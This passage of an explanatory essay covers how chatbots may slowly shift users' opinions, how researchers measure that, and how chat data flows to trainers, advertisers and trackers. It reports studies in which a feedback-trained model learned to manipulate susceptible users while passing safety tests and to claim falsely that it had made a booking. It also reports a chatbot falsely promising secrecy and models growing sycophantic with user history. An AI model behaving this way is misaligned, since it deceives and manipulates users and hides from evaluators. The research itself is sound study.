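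0.98^50 is about 0.36, so after 50 sessions she is at 52.7 and the logged value is about 53. She has gone from leaning towards landlords to leaning towards tenants, but no single session moved her by more than 0.4 points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

If the company then fits the next version of the chatbot to Marta's log, it will set the chatbot at 53. The gap between them will disappear, and her opinion will stop moving. The chatbot will then do very well on any check based on recent logs, because it matches her now stable opinion. But if the company had fitted the chatbot to her before the first session, it would have set the chatbot at 40.

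Real people don't drift this smoothly, and experiments suggest that 2 per cent per session is far too high for most political opinions.

### What a control group adds

A log that shows Marta at 40 in spring and 53 in autumn doesn't show why her opinion changed. Her sister might have lost a deposit in July, or Marta might have read a book about housing. The chatbot might also have influenced her in a way most people welcome, by giving her good reasons that she thought over and accepted.

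The average of all users can also move just because people who side with landlords get tired of the chatbot and leave.

Reading the messages closely may not reveal that a chatbot changed the user's mind. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. If users of ordinary chatbots behave the same way, a conversation that changes someone's mind may contain very little disagreement, and an analyst could easily conclude that the user had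 agreed all along.

A company could find out more by randomly giving half its users a version that stays neutral about landlords. The two groups would start out alike on average and live through the same news. If users of the tenant-friendly version went from 40 to 53 and the others from 40 to 48, other causes would explain 8 points and the chatbot's stance the remaining 5. The company would need to measure opinions outside the chat, because a chatbot that talks about landlords also prompts more remarks about them. It would also have to include people who stopped using the chatbot.

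The result would still be only an average. A difference of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that a quarter of users moved by 20 and the rest didn't move, so Marta couldn't tell from it whether the chatbot had changed her mind.

Detecting small effects also requires large experiments. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment with 37 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 13-point effect. For the same chance of detecting a 1-point effect, the company would need about 6,300 people per group.

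Researchers can also randomise what a chatbot promotes. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, without telling participants. They report that persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, readers' tastes can't explain the difference. In an ordinary sales log, the same choices would look like a preference for those books.

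### One chatbot and many users

The loop can also involve a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of users and an AI who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Users make their own imperfect observations and also consult the AI, which learns only from the users. Each user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that user told it earlier. The user therefore counts the same evidence twice, becomes too confident, and passes that confidence back to the AI.

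What happens next depends on a single product:

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI

A weight of 1 means treating someone else's belief as just as reliable as one's own. If the number of users multiplied by the weights in both directions is above 1, the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to push the product above 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

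Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, which makes this result less alarming for a chatbot with a billion users. If the AI treated the group as no better informed than one person, it would give each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01. Users would then have to trust the AI more than themselves to cross the threshold. The model also assumes that the AI has no other way of learning the right answer and that a right answer exists, which may not be true for opinions about landlords.

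The researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, the public collection of chats. After some new GPT versions came out, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. In other cases, variety increased over time. Without a control group, it's hard to tell whether the models had narrowed people's thinking or people had started using the chatbot for different things.

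### Which version of the user to please

Even if a control group shows that a chatbot moved Marta from 40 to 53, someone still has to decide which of the two opinions the company should try to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard training assumes a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each of the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. They define influence as any difference between how the person's preferences develop and how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. A control group is a practical way to estimate that difference.

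In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one at +100. Whether the AI should show him the theories depends on whether it goes by his values before or after the change.

| Whose judgement counts | What the AI should do | The cost |
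|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Never show him conspiracy theories | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI should keep him one, even if he later changes his mind |
| Bob at each moment | Show them, if it plans at least three steps ahead (−100 + 100 + 100 = +100) | The AI gains by making him easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Show them, even if it plans only one step ahead | His earlier objections count for nothing |

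Carroll and colleagues say that recommendation systems that maximise engagement over time resemble the middle row, and that the standard way of training chatbots, on people's comparisons of finished answers, resembles the last row. A heart tapped at the end of a long chat works in much the same way, because the user has already been through the conversation they are judging.

Relying on people's initial preferences can also go badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that follows his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him long after he comes to regret it.

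Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One allows the AI to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, this means doing nothing, because the two Bobs disagree about everything else. The researchers conclude that each rule either risks influence people don't want or is too cautious to be of much use.

We also can't tell from the scores which Bob is right. The scores could be the same if the AI encouraged a child to practise the piano and the child went from hating it to loving it, but many parents would want the AI to do this. A company could show Marta both of her scores and ask which she stands by, but she would choose based on the views that gave her a score of 53.

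### Training on susceptible users

If a company trains its chatbot on reactions that the chatbot can influence, the chatbot may learn to influence them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users.

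In conversations that resembled therapy, the simulated users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot supported something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. The chatbot soon learned to encourage such behavior. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever users seemed to believe, however extreme.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the other 98 per cent sensible advice. A tester who checked 1,000 randomly chosen users would find only about 20 whom the model treated badly. The model did no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

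The remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, though it improved the model's test scores. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but had a side effect in another scenario, where the chatbot had to book tickets and the booking system failed. The chatbot had learned to claim that it had made the booking. Filtering stopped it from making this false claim, but it tried to talk users out of their trips instead.

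These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The model was small, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiments show that a chatbot trained this way can find such users if they exist, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement.

Later evidence from real users, including OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, suggests that the incentive exists. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for chats that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated chats, those with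 a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

In some of the conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for people, who apparently sent them almost unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could see only single conversations and didn't know what users had valued beforehand. The ratings don't show that training on approval caused Claude's behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that some people may really want to let an AI decide for them. Still, a company that trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings without other checks would reward these potentially harmful conversations more than ordinary ones.

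### What a chatbot does with a long history

The users in Williams and colleagues' experiment influenced the model through training. A chatbot can also adapt to one person without further training if it has access to their earlier chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this access in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each.

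The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit forum posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each model answered separately with no information about the student, with the student's full chat history, and with a short profile that software had written from that history. Another model judged whether each answer suggested that the person had done anything wrong, and the researchers counted answers that didn't as excessive agreement.

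| Model | Excessive agreement with no history | Change with full history | Change with written profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

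The written profiles had the largest effect on three of the models. But the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalise answers, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information about the student. Llama also became 15 points more agreeable when given long, unrelated conversations, so some of its increase may have come from the length of the text.

Information about the student made more difference when the topic was politics. When two of the models explained possible government policies, their explanations reflected a student's views more closely only if the model had inferred those views correctly. The difference was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

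Here the chatbot moves towards the user's opinion, the reverse of the invented example, so Marta could stay at 40 and find that it increasingly agreed with her. The log would then contain fewer objections that might have changed her mind or shown how strongly she held her view, and a company might mistake her lack of doubt for a firm opinion.

It isn't clear that hearing one's own opinions from a chatbot strengthens them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI could strengthen or weaken people's political views in conversation. The AI made people less confident in their views, an effect that lasted up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that it could make them more confident. But the AI deliberately argued for people's views when trying to strengthen them, and a chatbot that quietly agrees with its user every evening may have a different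 effect. Also, a log that recorded only which side people took would not show a loss of confidence.

### How far opinions move

The best test of slow, hidden influence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against members' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

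Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.034, so the covert chatbot's real effect could be zero or perhaps three times the estimate. Even at three times the estimate, it would be much smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

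This makes the 2 per cent in Marta's example look much too high. If opinions on her 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is less than 1 point. Fifty sessions would produce that shift if each closed about 0.09 per cent of the gap, and she would end up at 41 instead of 53.

The covert chatbot probably had few chances to argue, because people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot and can change the subject when they do. Velez and colleagues therefore conclude that survey experiments, in which people have to sit through an argument, probably overstate the danger to democracies. The result is less reassuring about subjects that people discuss with chatbots every day.

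When people do sit through the argument, AI is very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

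The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a canvasser raised donations by about 7 pence per person, while talking with an AI raised them by about 21 pence.

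The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at about human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

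When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

A chatbot may also change minds without being told to persuade. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants read AI responses to factual claims and opinion questions, and in 21 per cent of cases they switched from their own position to the AI's opposing one. But the study measured this right after they had read the response.

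In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and that there is no evidence they are. This is a fair reason to doubt that AI is already changing opinions on a dramatic scale. It is a weaker reason to doubt small shifts among a chatbot's regular users, which would be hard to see without a control group.

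### Companions used for months

These experiments don't show what happens to someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants talked to unfamiliar chatbots, and the researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations build on one another. Velez and colleagues studied a single policy for eight weeks. Even studies of companionship tend to be short. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants talked to the study's chatbot once a week for a month.

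The combined effect of repeated conversations depends heavily on how quickly each one's effect fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), an earlier experiment, found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If each conversation moves someone by 1 point and 40 per cent of that remains after a month, one conversation a month would build up to 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points, and one a week to about 5. This assumes that the tenth conversation on a subject is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely if the chatbot has run out of new things to say.

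Companions may have less influence than the AI persuaders in these experiments, because a friendly chat about sisters contains few factual claims and most companions aren't trying to win an argument. But people may trust a companion more than a stranger, and they talk to it about everyday questions, such as how much they owe their family or whether to forgive a friend. These questions are closer to people's values than economic policy is. None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot changes people's values over months of use.

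To find out whether a companion chatbot changes its users' values, researchers could randomly give some volunteers a companion and ask the others to wait. They could measure everyone's values with the same questionnaire at the start, after six months and after a year, without letting the companion see the answers. They would also have to keep questioning people who stopped using it, because those who disagreed with the companion might be the most likely to leave.

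## What users are told and where their conversations go

Volunteers in an experiment like that would know who was studying them and why. Marta has only what her chatbot's company publishes, and she has never opened most of it. Those documents also leave out some of what happens to chats, which researchers found only by recording what their own browsers sent to other companies.

### What OpenAI does with chats

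OpenAI's terms affect hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. The main documents are its *US privacy policy* (2026) and *Europe privacy policy* (2026), but much of the detail is on help pages such as *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Ads in ChatGPT*. The table covers only personal accounts because business accounts have different terms.

| Subject | What OpenAI says | Source and date |
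|---|---|---|
| Training | It may train on chats unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new chats | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Feedback | If a user who has opted out rates a reply, it may still train on the whole conversation | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Retention | It keeps chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI, 24 August 2026 |
| Temporary chats | It doesn't train on them but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety | OpenAI, 2 December 2026 |
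| Human review | Authorised staff and contractors may read chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve models | OpenAI, 2 December 2026 |
| Inferred interests | On plans with ads, it keeps a list of topics for choosing them, which users can view and delete | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| Sensitive traits | It doesn't process sensitive data in order to infer characteristics about users | OpenAI, 18 May 2026 |

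Users can easily overlook the rule about feedback. If Marta opts out of training but later gives a thumbs-up to a reply about her sister, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, including what she said about her late shift and her opinion of the landlord.

Deletion has a similar limit. If a user allows training, OpenAI may remove identifying details from a chat and detach it from the account. Deleting the chat after that doesn't remove the detached copy. OpenAI doesn't say in its retention terms how soon it detaches chats, so Marta can't know how long she has to change her mind.

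Opting out also removes only one of the four reasons people may read a chat. OpenAI advises users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review or use, but that advice is hard to follow for someone who opened the chatbot to ask about a rash or a debt.

The scope of the statement about sensitive traits depends on which data count as sensitive. A remark about a landlord probably doesn't count, so the statement wouldn't obviously prevent OpenAI from inferring that Marta sides with tenants. OpenAI does infer at least one trait from ordinary conversation. It estimates whether a user is under 18, partly from the general topics they discuss, so that it can keep ads away from minors.

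Meta gives its users less choice, according to Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group. They reported in May 2026 that people couldn't opt out of having their Meta AI chats used for training. Owners of Meta's smart glasses could delete their voice recordings one at a time but couldn't turn off the collection. Human contractors could also review photos and videos shared with the assistant. When people delete their data from a Google product, such as its chatbot Gemini, Google says it keeps "some information" about their use of the product until they delete their whole Google account.

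### Designs that draw out more data

*Dark patterns* are design choices that manipulate or deceive users. Joshi and colleagues reviewed earlier research on websites, games and social media and identified 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. One of their five groups concerns data and memory. It includes defaults, such as ChatGPT's practice of saving every chat unless the user deletes it or chooses a temporary one. Companies can also collect data "to improve personalisation" and then use it for much more. Users can't easily object, because they don't know how much data personalisation needs.

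When the researchers told Meta AI that they wanted to tell it a secret, it replied that their secret was safe. When they asked it to promise, it wrote, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". The promise was false, because a company's staff may read such chats. Probably nobody at Meta wrote that line, since a language model can produce it by imitating how friends talk. But Meta chose how to train and instruct the model, and the promise misleads users who believe it, whoever wrote it.

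Other examples are less convincing. When asked about furnishing a home, ChatGPT and Claude requested room dimensions, existing furniture and a budget. Joshi and colleagues present this as prompting users to share more than they intended, while accepting that such questions can help, but an interior designer would ask the same things. ChatGPT also offered to interpret a user's lab results. The researchers classify this as exploiting a worried person, but ChatGPT suggested leaving out the name and ID number. Whether these questions are manipulative depends largely on what the company does with the answers, which nobody can see in the chat.

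Some chatbot operators also collect data about people who aren't users. In its US policy, OpenAI says that if users choose to connect their contacts, it uploads information from their address books, checks who else has an account and tells the user when others join. The people in the address book don't consent to this, and neither did the friends and relatives whose details Netanyahu's chatbot requested.

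Opting out can also be difficult. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the entire chat history. Their list shows forms manipulation might take, but not how common each is. The examples from their own tests are single conversations, and they warn that the same prompt may get a different reply another time.

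### How ChatGPT chooses ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had added countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It then announced 31 more in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

Ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. To choose an ad, OpenAI compares the topic and apparent intent of the current conversation with the ad's text, its landing page and the advertiser's targeting choices. Someone asking about recipes might see an ad for meal kits. If several ads fit, OpenAI decides which comes first based partly on their relevance and the advertisers' bids. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads.

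Even with personalisation off, OpenAI can use the current conversation to choose ads. In Europe, it asks for consent before personalising ads, but Free and Go users who refuse can still get "generic" ads based on the current chat, their location, the time of day and the type of device. OpenAI doesn't ask for consent to show these ads, relying instead on what European law calls legitimate interests. Free users can avoid ads completely by accepting fewer messages and giving up features such as image generation.

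OpenAI doesn't show ads in temporary chats, to people it believes are under 18, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. It also doesn't accept political ads. To keep ads away from an argument about rent control, for example, OpenAI's software has to recognise that the conversation is political.

OpenAI gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks, not chats, memories or names. It also receives data from advertisers, which can include a person's purchases, and has built a tracking tool called the OpenAI Pixel to measure the results of ads. A company that knows what someone said they wanted and what they later bought can compare that person's stated and revealed preferences, which a chat log alone rarely allows.

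Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram (Tang and Shin, 2026, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*). The connection between a chat and an ad is probably harder to spot there than in the chatbot itself. If Marta asks ChatGPT about a deposit and an ad for a removal firm appears below the answer, she can guess why, but she may not think of the chat if the same ad appears on Instagram two days later.

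### Whether people notice ads inside replies

OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and it labels them and shows them separately. Tang and Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, tested a riskier design in which the chatbot worked ads into its answers. When someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for instance, it would recommend a particular calorie-tracking app. They asked 179 people to do everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots: an ordinary chatbot, one that included ads without disclosing them, and one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. Participants didn't know that the study was about advertising.

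Half of the participants whose chatbot labelled its ads said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. The ads made the chatbot 3 to 4 per cent worse at many tasks, but many users preferred its answers and found them friendlier and more helpful. Some said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 60 people, so the true share who miss the labels could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 63 per cent. ChatGPT's ads appear in separate boxes, which should make them easier to notice, but the result is still a reason for caution about how OpenAI judges its own ads. In March 2026, OpenAI described low dismissal rates for ads as encouraging. People who don't notice an ad won't dismiss it either, so low dismissal rates are another form of implicit feedback that a company can easily misread as approval.

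### Titles and prompts sent to other companies

Chats can also reach outside companies through the web page. Many websites contain *trackers*, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do, to measure traffic or target ads. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, checked the websites of 42 chatbots between 6 and 20 May 2026. They created accounts, accepted all cookies, asked set questions and recorded everything their browser sent. Twenty-one of the websites sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts.

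| | 25 general chatbots | 17 chatbots for education, health or law |
|---|---|---|
| Sent conversation titles to a tracker | 13 | 8 |
| Sent exact prompts | 4 | 5 |
| Sent titles or prompts, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Sent both the email address and the conversation data to the same company | 8 | 7 |

Conversation titles leak because chatbot websites often use them as page titles, which trackers collect. The chatbot writes a short title after the user's first message. When the user later reopens the conversation, the site reports a new page view, and the tracker sends the page title to its owner. A title such as "Landlord won't return deposit" reveals what the conversation was about. In a follow-up test of nine general chatbots that had leaked, all nine sent out the title when the researchers opened an earlier conversation.

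You.com also exposed prompts by putting the user's question in the page's web address, which trackers routinely collect. It sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the text of each prompt. Two other sites used a Microsoft tool that records visits so that site owners can replay them. The tool captured the prompt before the chatbot had written a title.

Bekos and colleagues used invented questions, but their tests of specialised services show what real users might reveal. A health service sent a tracker a prompt that began, "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent the conversation's title and the user's email address in the same request, to both Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Some sites scrambled the email address, but a company that already has the address can usually still match it.

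A conversation's title is convenient for anyone trying to infer what people care about, because the chatbot has already summarised the conversation. Companies that run trackers can also use cookies to link one conversation to the next. Google and Meta each received titles or prompts from eight of the general chatbots. The audit shows what left the browser, but not whether any company used it to profile people.

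ChatGPT was among the 21. During the audit, its website sent conversation titles to Meta and the user's email address to Google. OpenAI had been telling users since February that it kept their conversations private from advertisers. That may have been accurate about the businesses buying ads in ChatGPT, but few readers would have expected conversation titles to go to Meta, one of the world's largest advertising companies. OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have since removed the trackers responsible.

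Bekos and colleagues think most of these leaks were accidental, because companies had installed tools designed for ordinary websites without considering what a page title contains on a chatbot's site. The quick removals fit this explanation, as does the decision by TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, to change its tracker's settings after the researchers contacted it. But several companies said in their privacy notices that they didn't sell or share data for targeted advertising while advertising trackers on their sites were collecting details of conversations.

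The researchers tested each site in very few sessions, all from the eastern United States, and didn't test mobile apps. They accepted all cookies, so their figures don't apply to people who refuse them.

Refusing non-essential cookies makes some difference. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues led from the IMDEA Networks research institute in Spain, examined nine well-known chatbots on the web and the Android apps that eight of them offered. Some outside services became active only after users accepted these cookies. But all nine chatbots included at least one advertising or tracking service, and the study found 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps shared conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots with outsiders.

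An address can be the most revealing of these. Oliveira and colleagues found that several providers let anyone with a conversation's address open the conversation. A tracker that received the address could therefore read the entire conversation, not just its title.

### What users know and expect

Few people use the privacy settings available to them. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in Britain who used chatbots at least once a month for *Hoovered up as a data point*. They left privacy out of the survey's title and description to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about it. Only 7 per cent, or about 15 people, had opted out of having their data used for training.

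Many participants also misunderstood what opting out or deleting a chat would do, and believed that a model could unlearn information it had already trained on. Companies have no practical way to do this for individual requests. People who believe that training is reversible have less reason to hurry, so the misunderstanding may help explain the 7 per cent. But participants also said they felt overwhelmed by the technology and cynical about whether protecting themselves would help. Some worried that companies could draw inferences about them without their knowledge.

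Americans don't seem to assume that their chats are private either. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. The sample had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole. Respondents rated their agreement that their chats would stay private at an average of 40, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Yet 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35 per cent their finances and 27 per cent their mental health.

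Of these users, 82 per cent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails, social media posts, and even their political or religious views. This may be because chats contain so much else, but people also reveal their political and religious views in chats without stating them outright.

How respondents felt about a use of their chats depended on what they got from it. They were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their history to give them more personal answers (63 out of 100) and roughly neutral about using it to improve product recommendations (47). They didn't want it used to make their social media posts more popular (27) or to moderate content there (33). The survey didn't ask about ads on social media, but these answers suggest that Meta's users may not want their AI chats used to choose the ads they see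 on Instagram.

Tran and colleagues then tested which details make sharing acceptable. Each person read 30 short scenarios in which somebody passed their ChatGPT conversations to another organisation. The recipient, purpose and safeguards varied randomly, and participants rated how appropriate each scenario was.

Scenarios in which nobody had told the user scored 4.2 points lower out of 100 than those in which somebody had asked for consent beforehand. Leaving in identifying details lowered scores by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered them by 1.4. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company made no detectable difference, nor did whether the purpose was research or advertising. The results make an advertising effect of much more than three points unlikely. However, people reading 30 nearly identical paragraphs may have stopped paying attention to some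 details, and the researchers accept that their scenarios may have missed distinctions found in real situations.

Telling users about the collection without asking for their consent scored only 0.4 points lower than asking, a difference that could easily be chance, although the study's summary emphasises informed consent. People may care more about knowing than about being able to refuse. Another possible explanation is the wording, since the scenarios stated that users were asked for consent but not that they gave it.

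The safeguards also made less difference than the emphasis on them suggests. Even with every safeguard in the study (asking for consent, anonymising the chats and removing identifying details), the predicted rating for sharing chats with a hospital to improve people's experience of AI was only 41 out of 100, so the average user leaned towards calling the sharing inappropriate.

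## Whether using the data without asking can be justified

How comfortable people are with a company using their chats doesn't determine whether the company is wrong to do it, because they may be uneasy about something harmless or comfortable with something they would object to if they understood it. An accurate privacy policy doesn't determine this either, since a company can honestly describe a practice it has no right to carry out.

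### What valid consent requires

Consent is valid only if people have the relevant information, understand it, are free to refuse, and agree to a specific purpose. UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* explains that the Common Rule, a set of US regulations for federally funded research, requires researchers to provide the information a reasonable person would want before deciding. The underlying principle is respect for persons, which *United in Big Data?* describes as hard to uphold when people don't know someone is collecting their data.

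Using a chat for one purpose can meet these conditions when using it for another does not. Suppose the chatbot company uses Marta's remarks about the film, her sister and the landlord in three ways. It trains the chatbot to give better answers, counts her as siding with tenants when it estimates public opinion, and lets a landlords' association send people like her messages meant to weaken their support for rent control.

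| Condition | Improving answers | Estimating public opinion | Targeting persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A clear notice about training may be enough | She needs to know that her remarks count as opinions, and who gets the result | She needs to know who wants to persuade her, of what, and what they have inferred about her |
| Understanding | Fairly easy, though many people think a model can unlearn their chats | Harder, because she has to see that talk about a film can reveal her politics | Hardest, because the persuader may gain from her not noticing |
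| Freedom to refuse | Real if she can opt out and keep the chatbot | Real if she can refuse this use and still allow training | Real only if she can refuse before the messages arrive |
| Specific purpose | "Improving answers" is specific enough if the company doesn't stretch it | A new purpose, so it needs its own question | Another new purpose, and one that may work against her |

How free someone is to refuse also depends on what they would lose. If the only way to refuse is to stop using the chatbot, Marta would lose a source of film tips, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may lose their main confidant, so their agreement is much less free.

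Secrecy doesn't seem to be essential to the method, though a persuader might object that asking first would ruin it. In the eight-week field experiment on political views, a single openly persuasive conversation moved people far more than the covert chatbot did.

### The case for going ahead

A company could defend using chats without a separate question like this:

1. Users accepted terms that allow it.
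2. The company uses only totals, so it exposes nobody.
3. Asking people would distort their answers.
4. The data help to build models that serve people better, which benefits users.

Accepting terms proves little if people haven't read them. According to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, mentioning AI training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean that users expect it. The company can reply that the terms of a bank account are binding even though hardly anyone reads them. But people know roughly what a bank account involves, and they would be astonished if the terms allowed the bank to advise a political party on how to approach them. Unread terms can therefore lend some support to uses that people would have guessed, such as improving answers, but very little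 to uses that would surprise them.

Sharing only totals does protect individuals, and ethics boards often give this a lot of weight. The 2026 study *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* ran experiments on Meta's platforms without asking anyone's consent. The board at the University of California, Davis, decided that this didn't meet the rules' definition of human research, because the researchers had received only totals from Meta and had no way to contact the people involved.

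But totals can still be used against a group. Suppose a company studies 10,000 users who work night shifts and finds that 7,000 side with tenants. If Marta, one of those users, refuses to take part, the share is still 70.0 per cent. Nobody can work out her opinion from that total. But a campaign that knows she works nights can guess that she sides with tenants, with a 70 per cent chance of being right, and send her a message written for people who do. Her refusal doesn't protect her, because the other users' data reveals the pattern.

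Aggregate results can also expose a group to people who wish it harm. If a company reported that members of a religious minority in one city often ask about emigrating, the report might endanger all of them even though it named nobody. Leaving small groups out of the results wouldn't protect this minority if it were large.

Defenders can reply that censuses and polls reveal such patterns too, and that a government can't fix night workers' housing problems if it doesn't know about them. That is a good reason to collect the figures, but it matters who receives them. People can read and dispute a published poll that describes them, but tenants can't do that if a company sells the same figures privately to a landlords' association.

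The third premise, about distortion, confuses asking for an opinion with asking for permission. In the experiment on AI interviews, asking people for their reasons shifted their views on immigration. But the people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had already had those conversations, so asking for permission couldn't change what they had said.

A better version of the premise is that people who agree to take part may differ from people who refuse. Suppose users are evenly split between tenants and landlords, and 62 per cent of those who side with tenants agree, compared with 58 per cent of those who side with landlords. In the resulting sample, 51.7 per cent will side with tenants instead of 50. This bias matters, but chat logs already have selection errors of this kind, and a company that asks can at least count the refusals.

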